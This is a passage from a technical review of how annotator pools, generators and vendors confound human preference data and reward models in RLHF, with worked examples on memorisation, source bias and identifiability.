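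Age may not be the whole explanation, because participants chose their own topics and older people may have asked about different things. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically tied, so their ranks can shift several places by chance.

### Automated judges lean towards the crowd

Developers often replace human annotators with a language model that judges which response is better, and justify this by reporting how often the judge agrees with people. *Whose Gold?* tested three such judges on MultiPref, two from the Qwen family and one from Google. On pairs where the judge gave the same answer regardless of response order, the first Qwen model matched the crowd's label 53.8% of the time and the experts' label 46.9%. The other two also matched the crowd more often than the experts, by 5.2 percentage points for the second Qwen model and 3.7 for Google's.

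The lean is small and depends somewhat on the analysis. In Jha's planned main analysis, which uses all pairs, the three gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the confidence intervals touched zero. Swapping the order of the responses had a much larger effect, reversing the judges' choices on 24% to 45% of pairs.

Jha first attributed the lean to noise in the labels, but then the more consistent judges should have leaned more, and they leaned less. The judges may instead have learned crowd-like preferences from their training data, which Jha could not test. The figures from Findeis and colleagues suggest a simpler reason. GPT-4 Turbo favors length and formatting even more than the crowdworkers do, so a judge with similar preferences would agree with the crowd more than with the experts.

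Reward models also learn from individual labels, and Jha expects them to inherit the pool's disagreements in the same way. But Jha trained no reward models, so this is a conjecture.

### Larger gaps between whole datasets

Comparisons between datasets show that some features make a response more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another. These comparisons are also much harder to interpret. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference dataset as the product of three distributions: the prompts, the responses to each prompt, and the labels given to those responses. All three change from one dataset to the next, but only the labels come from the annotators' judgement.

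Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair of responses. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data into a few recognisable components, reduced these differences to 32 features per dataset. A language model described each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. To compare datasets, they had a language model mark a chosen set of features on 10,000 random pairs from each.

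Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Reddit users rewarded a critical stance, which annotators for Community Alignment penalised. Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, which was the most heavily penalised of the features compared in PRISM. Using a different method, Findeis and colleagues also found that PRISM participants preferred politer and less casual answers than Arena users did, although both groups liked longer, more confident and more accurate ones.

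PRISM's organisers asked participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. A joke that suits a casual chat may be unwelcome in those conversations, whoever the annotator is. Neither study compares the two datasets on matched topics, so the difference in tone could come largely from the prompts.

Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF show opposite preferences about refusing harmful requests. On Chatbot Arena, refusing lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, while in HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 percentage points. Anthropic told the annotators of HH-RLHF's harmlessness data to judge harmlessness. Arena's users wrote the requests themselves and had an obvious reason to vote against a refusal. The people, their instructions and their prompts all differ between the two datasets, and any of these differences could account for the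 reversal.

In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. The prompts are a more likely cause than the annotators' politics, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the researchers who read the pairs found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn from such pairs that people dislike the subject.

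Datasets can also differ before anyone labels them, because developers generate the responses in different ways. A dataset can only show preferences about things that vary between its responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to hold conversations guided by their values. PRISM used 21 models, whose answers differ mainly in style and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment used a single model instructed to reflect diverse values, so its answers differ in topic and outlook.

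Differences in disagreement between datasets may also reflect their prompts. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues examined, 20% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on involved a choice between two kinds of refusal. None of the HelpSteer2 pairs did, probably because HelpSteer2's prompts gave the models fewer reasons to refuse.

Annotators' preferences also vary within a single dataset. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% had the opposite preference. A vendor that recruited mostly from that minority would deliver labels that tended to favor paragraphs. Measuring how much of a gap between two datasets comes from the annotators would require both groups to judge the same pairs (bridge items).

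### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A buyer can also change a pool after collecting the labels by discarding raters who seem unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a filter flips the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and raises the average rating by more than 13 points out of 100.

The paper uses two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, but both figures come from PluriHarms, which contains no preference pairs. To build PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They chose many borderline prompts because people were likely to disagree about them.

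The filter first sorts the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, it divides the variance of the rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected from an equal number of that rater's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

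Drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority judgement on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% is close to the two counts combined (28 of 150, or 18.7%), so it probably overstates the filter's effect. The 13-point rating change also overstates the effect, because it is the difference between the two halves. Dropping one of two equal halves moves the overall average by only half as much, or about 6.6 points.

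The ratio is also a doubtful measure of reliability, because Li and colleagues deliberately varied the severity of the prompts. A careful rater who separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme can get a higher ratio than someone who scores everything about self-harm at 90.

Raters with lower ratios judged the prompts to be more harmful overall (correlation −0.65), so the filter produces a stricter pool as well as a more uniform one. Two vendors could start with the same raters, screen them differently, and deliver different labels.

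Ghafouri and colleagues give more direct evidence that individual raters are inconsistent. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, when a rater scored two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. It is unclear how common such inconsistency is in PRISM, because the paper's main table shows conflicting scores on 19.9% of similar items, while a robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 54.9%.

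### Small differences among InstructGPT's labellers

The main evidence against large pool effects comes from an older paper, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. The paper tested whether only the people who had trained the model preferred its outputs. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI supplied the training data and made the main evaluations. OpenAI selected them with a test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful text. It then hired a second set of labellers who produced no training data.

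The new labellers ranked the models much as the original ones had, and also strongly preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3. Like MultiPref's crowdworkers, they had been screened less but labelled no less consistently, agreeing with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original group.

The two groups were quite similar, however. They came from the same vendors, and the only difference in recruitment that the paper describes is that the second group skipped the screening test. Agreement on the overall result was also easy to reach, because labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time in direct comparisons. A shift of two or three percentage points, like those in MultiPref, would not change which model they preferred overall. The two groups could still have disagreed about many individual pairs.

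OpenAI came closer to measuring such disagreement in a second experiment, which divided its training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. All five groups had passed the same screening and worked under the same instructions, so the 2.8-point drop measures the effect of changing individuals within one pool rather than switching to a different pool.

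## Whether reward models learn the source

A reward model receives only the prompt and the two responses, not the labeller's identity, so it can learn about a source only through traces in the text, such as a generator's phrasing, a vendor's usual topics or the way one group of people writes prompts. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for such traces by measuring which preference pairs a reward model has to memorise and which it can predict without training on them.

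### What a reward model has to memorise

Their measure, counterfactual memorisation (CM), compares models that trained on a given pair with models that did not. For a pair with chosen response *y*⁺ and rejected response *y*⁻,

CM = E[ *p*(*y*⁺ preferred to *y*⁻) | pair in the training data ] − E[ *p*(*y*⁺ preferred to *y*⁻) | pair not in the training data ]

Here *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice, and E is an average over training runs. If models that trained on a pair give that choice an average probability of 0.95 and the others give it 0.40, the score is 0.55, and the models that trained on the pair got it right largely because it was in their training data. A score near zero can mean that both averages are high (an easy pair) or that both are low (a hard pair), so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

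The researchers used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. They drew 25 subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each subset, starting from Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets. The researchers held out whole users, so a model tested on an unseen pair had not been trained on any of that person's other choices.

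They then trained a small neural network to predict these scores from features of each pair, including which model wrote each response, who the user was, and the length and tone of the responses. They ranked the features using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its input features.

In PRISM, the model that wrote the response had the largest average influence on memorisation (0.45), followed by the strength of the user's preference (0.25) and length and complexity (0.20). The reward models consistently scored some of PRISM's 21 models above others, in much the same order as the users did. When a user preferred an answer from a generally unpopular model, the reward models did only moderately worse than usual on pairs they had trained on, but much worse on unseen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate a model's characteristic style with quality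 and memorise the exceptions.

Some of this is what a good reward model should do. If one model writes better answers, its answers should score higher on average, and a predictor that is unsure about a pair is more likely to be right if it picks the stronger model. The analysis does not separate this deserved advantage from an undeserved one. Model identity alone explained only 2% of the variation in memorisation, so it seems to matter mainly in combination with other features.

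The training schedule probably increased memorisation too. Accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one pass through the data (65% in PRISM, falling to 63%), but the researchers trained for three passes to study memorisation beyond that point. A developer who stops earlier should see less memorisation. Model size seems to matter less, since a smaller set of runs with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

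### An education effect that may be a recruitment effect

In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the responses, so generator identity cannot explain differences in memorisation. User characteristics had the second-largest influence in this dataset, after preference strength. Most of this influence came from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's unseen choices much less well.

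Verhoeven and colleagues checked whether less educated participants wrote different prompts, and found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics discussed. The clearest difference was in how these participants had joined the project. Nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave, which the organisers had designed to raise their share.

| Share of all users | At most secondary education | Some post-secondary | Post-secondary qualification or higher |
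|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2% | 6% | 79% |
| Second wave | 13% | 1% | none |

Verhoeven and colleagues therefore describe the recruitment wave as a dataset artefact that the reward models memorised. But the table shows that wave and education are almost completely confounded. Separating them would require comparing less educated users across the two waves. The paper does not report this comparison, and the first wave had only about 15 such users out of some 770. Similar topics don't rule out an effect of education either, since people can ask similar questions but prefer different answers.

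The reward models may also not have learned the wave at all. When the researchers held out one person from the second wave, the training data still included most of the others. A model that had learned to recognise second-wave members and predict their tastes should have done well on the held-out person, but the models did badly. This result fits better with a model that memorised individual choices. That could happen if the second wave's labels were noisier, or if its members' tastes differed from the majority's and the text gave the model no way to recognise them.

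Verhoeven and colleagues say their findings are associations, not causal estimates of how the reward models work. Their estimates of performance on unseen pairs are also noisy because they had only five held-out runs per pair.

### Guessing the label from the generator

Predicting the labels from source alone shows more directly how much source could matter. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for three benchmarks of human preferences between AI-generated videos. Its predictor used only the identities of the two generators that made each pair, and picked the video from the generator that had won more often against the other in the rest of the data.

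This predictor matched the human label on 77.4% of pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench, 74.1% in GenAI-Bench and 78.2% in VBench-2.0. VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences between videos, matched 73.2%, 69.9% and 50.6% of the same labels, even though it had both videos as input. Some other reward models did better than the predictor on GenAI-Bench, where the best reached 80.8%. On VBench-2.0, none of the nine reward models tested scored above 66.2%.

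These figures show that a reward model could do well by recognising the generator, but not that any model does. Generators differ greatly in quality. In VideoGen-RewardBench, the weakest won 16.8% of its comparisons and the strongest 80.9%, so most labels would favour the video from the stronger generator even if annotators judged every video on its merits.

Li and colleagues looked for evidence that VideoReward uses generator identity by comparing each VBench-2.0 generator's win rate according to human judges with its win rate according to VideoReward's scores.

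| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Win rate with people | Win rate by VideoReward's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% |
| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% |

VideoReward overrates the two generators it trained on and underrates the two it did not. The clearest example is CogVideo, which won 44.8% of its comparisons in VideoGen-RewardBench, a benchmark from the same collection as VideoReward's training data. VideoReward seems to have learned CogVideo's standing there and applied it to another benchmark, where people liked CogVideo much less.

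The researchers point out that with four generators, chance alone would produce this pattern one time in eight. The Kling entry is also uncertain because VBench-2.0 uses a different version of Kling from those in VideoGen-RewardBench. VideoReward still ranks the four generators in the same order as people do.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained a reward model of the same size and design as VideoReward on 160,000 artificial pairs, with no human preference labels. They made most of these pairs by damaging or altering one aspect of a video, for example by shuffling its segments. In five of the eight kinds of pair, both videos came from the same generator, so recognising the generator was little help in training.

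On a larger set of VBench-2.0 pairs, this model was 3.8 points more accurate than VideoReward. On VideoGen-RewardBench, which uses generators that VideoReward was trained on, it was 1.7 points less accurate. A learned ranking of generators would produce this difference, although the two training sets differ in many other ways.

### Familiar styles in text

Reward models for text also overrate some generators. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared reward scores with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which summarise each model's wins and losses. The difference between two models' Elo ratings implies how often each should beat the other. *CHARM* defines the mismatch as the gap between a model's expected win rate and the win rate implied by the reward scores, divided by the higher of the two models' expected win rates. If the Elo ratings imply that a model should win 40% of the time and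 the reward scores imply 78%, the mismatch is 0.38/0.60, or about 0.63.

When one fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 was compared with GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch was between 0.51 and 0.64 for four of the five reward models and 0.16 for the fifth. The reward model with the largest mismatch, from the Skywork family, also chose responses in which emojis appeared 2.4 times as often as in those it rejected.

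Other models that the reward models overrated had also been through preference optimisation, which is further training to produce answers that people prefer or that reward models score highly. This makes the finding harder to interpret, because such a model may already have learned to produce features that reward models score highly. A reward model could then overrate its answers without having trained on them.

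In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured style without relying on visible features such as emojis. They used ten language models to calculate the probability of each of 4,800 responses by 24 models, adjusting for length. From each language model's figure they subtracted the median of the other nine, so a high result means that the response sounds more like that model than like the rest. They then correlated these results with the scores from five reward models.

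Averaged over the ten language models, the size of the correlation was 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Squaring the correlations suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% for those models. The effect is mostly weak, but it was present in all five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

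Even these correlations may not be entirely due to style. Fein and colleagues pooled responses to different prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. Some prompts may have both higher scores and answers that suit a particular language model. Responses in a particular style may also have better content.

A reward model's bias toward a familiar style doesn't have to come from the preference labels either. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher. A reward model starts as a language model, so it may have acquired this bias before it was trained on any preference labels.

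Some evidence also suggests that wording does not play a large role. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used one language model to paraphrase every response, which should remove much of the original style, and the reward models' preferences persisted. However, the responses in that benchmark differ in whether they meet a particular user's requirements, and paraphrasing preserves this difference. Style could matter more when two responses have similar content.

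### Planting a source in the training data

All these studies examined an existing link between source and label, but Song, Park and colleagues (2026) created one in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They trained three open language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the chosen responses without first training a separate reward model.

Each training pair offered two products for a shopping request, and the label favoured the product that met more of the requirements. The researchers replaced the real shop names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. One name in each pair was the target, and it appeared on the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the 5,000 training pairs. They then tested the models on products that satisfied the request equally well.

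| Training pairs with the target name on the better product | How often the models chose the target name between equally good products |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49.4% to 51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1% to 75.1% |
| 20% | 24.5% to 28.5% |

The ranges cover the three models, each averaged over three pairs of names. Before training, the models chose the target about half the time, and because the names were invented, the models can't have already learned a preference for any of them. The association in the training data must have caused the preference.

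The same procedure changed the models' existing preferences for real shops. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time. After training on data in which each shop had the better product equally often, the rate fell to 50% to 52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the models chose it 18% to 25% of the time in the test.

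The labels in this experiment were correct because they depended only on how well each product met the request. Source confounding in the strict sense also requires the source to affect the judgement, which it did not do here. The models still gave weight to the shop's name because it predicted the better product. A reward model could learn the same shortcut from preference data in which one generator usually writes the better answer.

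The experiment is weaker evidence about annotator pools. Its sources were shops named in the text, whereas a response does not show who will judge it, so a reward model would have to infer the pool from the topic or the way the prompt is written. Visibility mattered in another of Song and colleagues' tests, where AI agents chose among real search results. Hiding web addresses and source names moved the average preference score about six percentage points closer to zero, for both favoured and disfavoured sources. It is also uncertain how closely a separate reward model would follow the DPO results, although both methods learn from the same kind of pair.

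### Recruitment waves and vendors

The evidence that reward models learn the source is strongest for generator identity. Studies of text and video both find reward models that overrate particular generators, and Song and colleagues show that preference training can create a similar bias where none existed. It remains unclear how much of a generator's advantage is undeserved. The evidence for recruitment waves comes from one dataset with one extra wave, and education explains the result equally well.

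Public evidence on whether reward models learn the source is thinnest for vendors, partly because released datasets seldom allow anyone to test it. The two vendors in HelpSteer3-Preference never labelled the same pairs, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF does not identify its annotators. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, 115 people labelled HH-RLHF but 28 of them supplied most of the labels, and the public data contain only aggregated preferences. So nobody outside Anthropic can train a reward model on some annotators' labels and test it on the others'. OpenAI did run such a test for InstructGPT, but all the groups of annotators went through the same screening.

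However, a reward model can learn a vendor's effect without identifying the vendor. If Translated's weaker labels for the non-English pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference also come with less consistent choices, a reward model will learn smaller score differences for those prompts, using only the prompt's language as a cue. This is a prediction from how the Bradley–Terry model fits labels, not a measured result.

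### From the reward to the language model

Errors in a reward model matter most when a developer trains a language model against it. *DynaCF* (2026) warns that this training can amplify shortcuts such as a preference for length or formatting. How much it could amplify an error from a source depends on *β*, the weight that the developer gives to the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The language model that best balances reward against this penalty gives a response *y* to prompt *x* the probability

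π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / *β* )

where π₀ is the starting model, *r* is the reward and the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". An undeserved bonus of *b* therefore multiplies the odds of a response by exp(*b*/*β*), and a small *β* makes this factor very large.

In the earlier example, a reward model learned a bonus of 0.85 for opening with a summary, because the generator that wrote this way won 70% of its comparisons by being more accurate. Suppose that a language model opens 10% of its answers with a summary before it is trained against this reward model, and that its answers are otherwise equally good. Training raises that share to 21% with *β* = 1, 38% with *β* = 0.5 and 99.8% with *β* = 0.1. A feature that was associated with winning in 70% of comparisons can therefore end up in nearly every answer without making the answers more accurate.

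Differences in consistency between annotator pools would have a subtler effect. If one pool's labels double the score differences for medical prompts, training will change the language model as much on those prompts as if *β* were half as large. In the earlier example, a shared difference of 0.8 became 1.6 for medical prompts and 0.4 for casual ones. With *β* = 0.5, training would multiply the odds of the better answer by about 25 for medical prompts and 2.2 for casual ones, when the factor should be about 5 for both.

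These calculations are inferences about ideal training, which real training only approximates. The same mechanism amplifies both correct and mistaken preferences. Any error that raises the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally still cancels out, and a bonus for a particular generator matters only to the extent that the language model can imitate the features that produced it. Adding emojis is easier than matching a stronger model's accuracy. Fein and colleagues warn that a language model may receive inflated rewards for writing in a style familiar to its reward model, but they did not train one to test this.

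Two of the other studies trained models against different rewards. Li and colleagues trained the same video generator three times, using VideoReward and two reward models trained on the team's artificial pairs. When human judges compared the three versions, the VideoReward version won 43.3% of its match-ups, while the others won 55.4% and 51.2%.

Zhu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs ranked by the Skywork reward model, and again on pairs ranked by a version they corrected using Arena ratings. They tested the resulting models on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. On the most lenient measure, the score was 72.1 before training, 72.3 with the original rewards and 74.5 with the corrected ones.

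Both results suggest that training against a better reward model produces a better language model. Neither shows that generator identity was responsible, because the rewards also differed in other ways. To test for source confounding, an experiment would have to train language models against two rewards that differed only in how the developer assigned sources to pairs.

Training could also make the error harder to notice. Developers usually collect the next round of preference pairs from the updated language model. If nearly all its answers open with a summary, annotators will rarely see a pair where only one response does, so their labels will contain almost no information that could correct the bonus.

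## When source and preference can be told apart

Collecting more labels doesn't always help separate the effect of a source from people's preferences. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data, collected in the same way, would determine its value. If a quantity isn't identifiable, at least two explanations predict the same data.

### Three conditions, and how ordinary collection breaks them

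Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three conditions from causal inference. When all three hold, recorded labels show what people would prefer. Here, *L*(*x*; *y*, *y*′) is the label a person would give to prompt *x* with responses *y* and *y*′, whether or not they ever see that pair, and *L* is the label in the dataset.

Consistency means that the label in the dataset is the one the person would give to the pair they saw. It fails if the record isn't one person's judgement of one pair. The merged labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, average three people's answers. Consistency also fails if an annotator's patience with long answers depends on the pairs that came just before, because the label then reflects those pairs too. Similarly, if the instructions change, the same pair has a different potential label under each version, so the dataset has to record which version applied.

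There must also be no unmeasured confounders. This condition fails when annotators write their own prompts or when each vendor handles a different topic. Recording the source can fix this, because the condition then has to hold only within each source. It still fails if a vendor sends medical prompts to its doctors and the dataset records only the vendor's name.

Overlap, which statisticians also call positivity, means that every pair has some chance of reaching an annotator:

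0 < P(*X* = *x*, *Y* = *y*, *Y*′ = *y*′) < 1

If the analysis adjusts for the source, this has to be true within every source. When all three conditions hold,

E[ *L*(*x*; *y*, *y*′) ] = E[ *L* | *X* = *x*, *Y* = *y*, *Y*′ = *y*′ ]

The left side is the average label the whole population would give a pair, and the right side is the average label in the data. The Bradley–Terry model converts this average into a difference between two scores, so that difference is identifiable too.

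No text dataset satisfies overlap literally, because there are far too many possible pairs to include, and often at most one person scores each pair that is included. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore offer a weaker version. If the reward depends on the text only through certain latent features, such as the topic of the prompt and the accuracy, length and tone of the response, the data need to contain every combination of those features, but not every text. For example, a question about a sore knee can stand in for one about a sore shoulder.

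This weaker condition relies on a complete list of the features that matter, and nobody has one. A reward model has to learn the features from the same data, where it may miss a real cause or mistake a correlated feature for it. Some combinations of features are also rare, such as informal answers to professional questions, or answers that are both short and complete. The condition is stricter with several sources, because each combination has to occur within each source.

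The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that data from several environments can sometimes identify a reward under weaker assumptions, but they leave the case of several preference datasets to future work.

### Two identical columns

A small design matrix shows what happens when overlap fails completely. Take the earlier example in which vendor A labels all the medical prompts and vendor B all the casual ones, and suppose that

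log-odds of choosing the more detailed answer = *α* + *τ* · (medical) + *ν* · (vendor A)

Each row of the matrix is a group of labels, and each column shows whether a term applies to that group.

| Group of labels | Constant (*α*) | Medical (*τ*) | Vendor A (*ν*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts, labelled by A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Casual prompts, labelled by B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The "medical" and "vendor A" columns are identical, so the predictions depend only on the sum *τ* + *ν*, which was 2.0 in the example. Statistical software often prints separate estimates anyway. A program that drops redundant columns assigns the whole 2.0 to whichever column it keeps. A program that penalises large coefficients splits the total into about 1.0 each. Neither result matches the true values, 0.8 and 1.2.

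Genomics has the same limit. *Flexible experimental designs for valid single-cell RNA-sequencing experiments allowing batch effects correction* (Song, Chan and Wei, 2020) describes a design in which one batch contains cell types 1 and 2 and another contains types 3 and 4. No method can separate batch effects from cell-type effects in this design, because different combinations of the two produce the same distribution of data. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi simulated gene-expression data with four degrees of confounding in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (2014). When no gene truly differed between the two groups, the correction method ComBat did not remove the bias that confounding had introduced into their accuracy estimates. They conclude that some design faults cannot be corrected after the data are collected.

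If vendor B also labels some medical prompts, the matrix gains the row 1, 1, 0, so the two columns differ and the vendor and topic effects can be estimated separately. The log-odds are 1.4 for vendor A on medical prompts, 0.2 for vendor B on medical prompts and −0.6 for vendor B on the other topic. Comparing the vendors on medical prompts gives *ν* = 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, and comparing the topics within vendor B gives *τ* = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This calculation assumes that A differs from B by the same amount on both topics. Checking this requires the full crossed design, in which both vendors label both topics.

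### The split in HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference is a real case of complete confounding between vendor and language. Its design matrix, for the factors that the paper describes, looks like this:

| Subset | Pairs | Non-English | Translated | Coding | ShareGPT prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Science | 4,918 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding | 8,857 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
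| Multilingual | 8,063 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The column for non-English prompts is identical to the column for the vendor Translated, because Translated annotated all of the non-English prompts and no others. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published, Scale AI's annotators had to flag and skip tasks that required fluency in another language, and Translated's annotators had to skip tasks that required coding. The dataset has no pairs that belong to more than one area, such as coding questions in languages other than English.

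The ShareGPT column is the sum of the "Translated" and "Coding" columns, so an analysis that includes the vendor and the type of task can't estimate a separate effect of the prompt collection.

The multilingual subset also differs from the others in other ways. Only the multilingual annotators were told to penalise answers in the wrong language. About 57% of the annotators for general pairs were in the United States, compared with about 6% of those for multilingual pairs. The written justifications average 144 characters in the multilingual subset and between 223 and 247 in the other three. The multilingual justifications might be shorter because of the vendor's training, because people were writing in a second language, or because the prompts were easier.

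The company had a good reason for the division, since annotators must know Korean to judge answers in Korean. But Wang and colleagues asked all annotators to write their justifications in English, so many of Translated's annotators could presumably have judged some of the general English pairs too. Those labels would have added the missing row. The team trained separate reward models on the English and multilingual subsets, as well as a joint one. Each separate model still learns the habits of its own vendor, though not those of the other.

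### How much a little overlap helps

To measure the effect of partial overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with its separate helpful and harmless parts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so that each pair had a label under both objectives. This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to choose how strongly the prompt type followed the objective:

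*ρ* = P(type of prompt = annotator's objective)

The two always match at *ρ* = 1.0, as in the original data, and are unrelated at *ρ* = 0.5. The researchers built six training sets of 30,000 pairs each, with *ρ* from 0.5 to 1.0 and equal numbers of labels for the two objectives.

They trained three kinds of reward model on text representations from Llama-3-8B, keeping its weights fixed. All three received the objective but not the prompt type. The base model takes the objective as an input alongside the text. The multihead model converts the text into a shared internal representation, then uses a separate output network, or head, for each objective.

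The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. If the guess succeeds, the representation probably contains the prompt type, which in confounded data is a strong clue to the objective. Training solves

min over *θ*, *w* and max over *φ* of [ *L*ᵣ(*θ*, *w*) − *λ* · *L*ₐ(*θ*, *φ*) ]

Here *L*ᵣ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and *L*ₐ is the guessing network's error. The parameters *θ* produce the representation, *w* are the parameters of the two heads, and *φ* are those of the guessing network. The guessing network is trained to reduce its error, while the representation is trained to increase that error and still predict preferences. The weight *λ* balances the representation's two aims and was 1 in these experiments.

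The important test uses mismatched pairs, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness. The table shows the percentage of labels each model predicted correctly, averaged over five training runs.

| *ρ* in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 67.3 |
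| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 68.4 |

With complete confounding, every model's accuracy falls below 55% on mismatched pairs, not far above guessing. The adversarial model does worst on those pairs and best on matched ones, so anyone who tested the models only on data like their training data would have chosen it. It fails because its helpfulness head was never trained on helpfulness labels for provocative prompts, and hiding the prompt type doesn't make up for those missing labels.

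A little overlap changes the result considerably. At *ρ* = 0.9, where one training pair in ten is mismatched, the adversarial model reaches 58.9%. It has then made just over half of its total improvement between *ρ* = 1.0 and *ρ* = 0.5, and at *ρ* = 0.8 it has made about three-quarters. The base model gains only one point between *ρ* = 1.0 and *ρ* = 0.9, so the architecture matters once there is some overlap.

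Not all of the adversarial model's advantage comes from removing confounding. At *ρ* = 0.5, the text contains no clue to the objective for the guessing network to use, yet the adversarial model still beats the multihead model by 0.8 points, perhaps because the extra term discourages overfitting. Its largest lead is 2.7 points, at *ρ* = 0.8.

Real preference datasets would be harder to handle, because the models in this experiment were given each label's objective, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge developers usually can't observe. The mismatched labels were also synthetic in both the training and test data, so the scores measure agreement with those labels, not with new human judgements.

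### Correlated features

Weak overlap harms reward models even when the labels are perfect and there is only one source. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored for truthfulness, instruction following and other qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and computed the labels from it. They then trained reward models on only the text and the labels, using sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in the correlation between the two scores.

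| Correlation in training | Pairs where the features disagree | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The features disagree when one response is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better. Only these pairs show how much weight to give each feature. The second column comes from the formula ½ − arcsin(*ρ*)/π, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive for normally distributed scores, so its values are approximate for the real data.

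Disagreeing pairs are harder regardless of the correlation, because the two features partly cancel, which probably explains the gap in the first row. The correlation lowers scores by another 6.7 points on those pairs, but by only 1.7 on an ordinary test. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. Unlike complete confounding, this problem shrinks with more data, because there are some informative pairs, though few.

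### Connectivity

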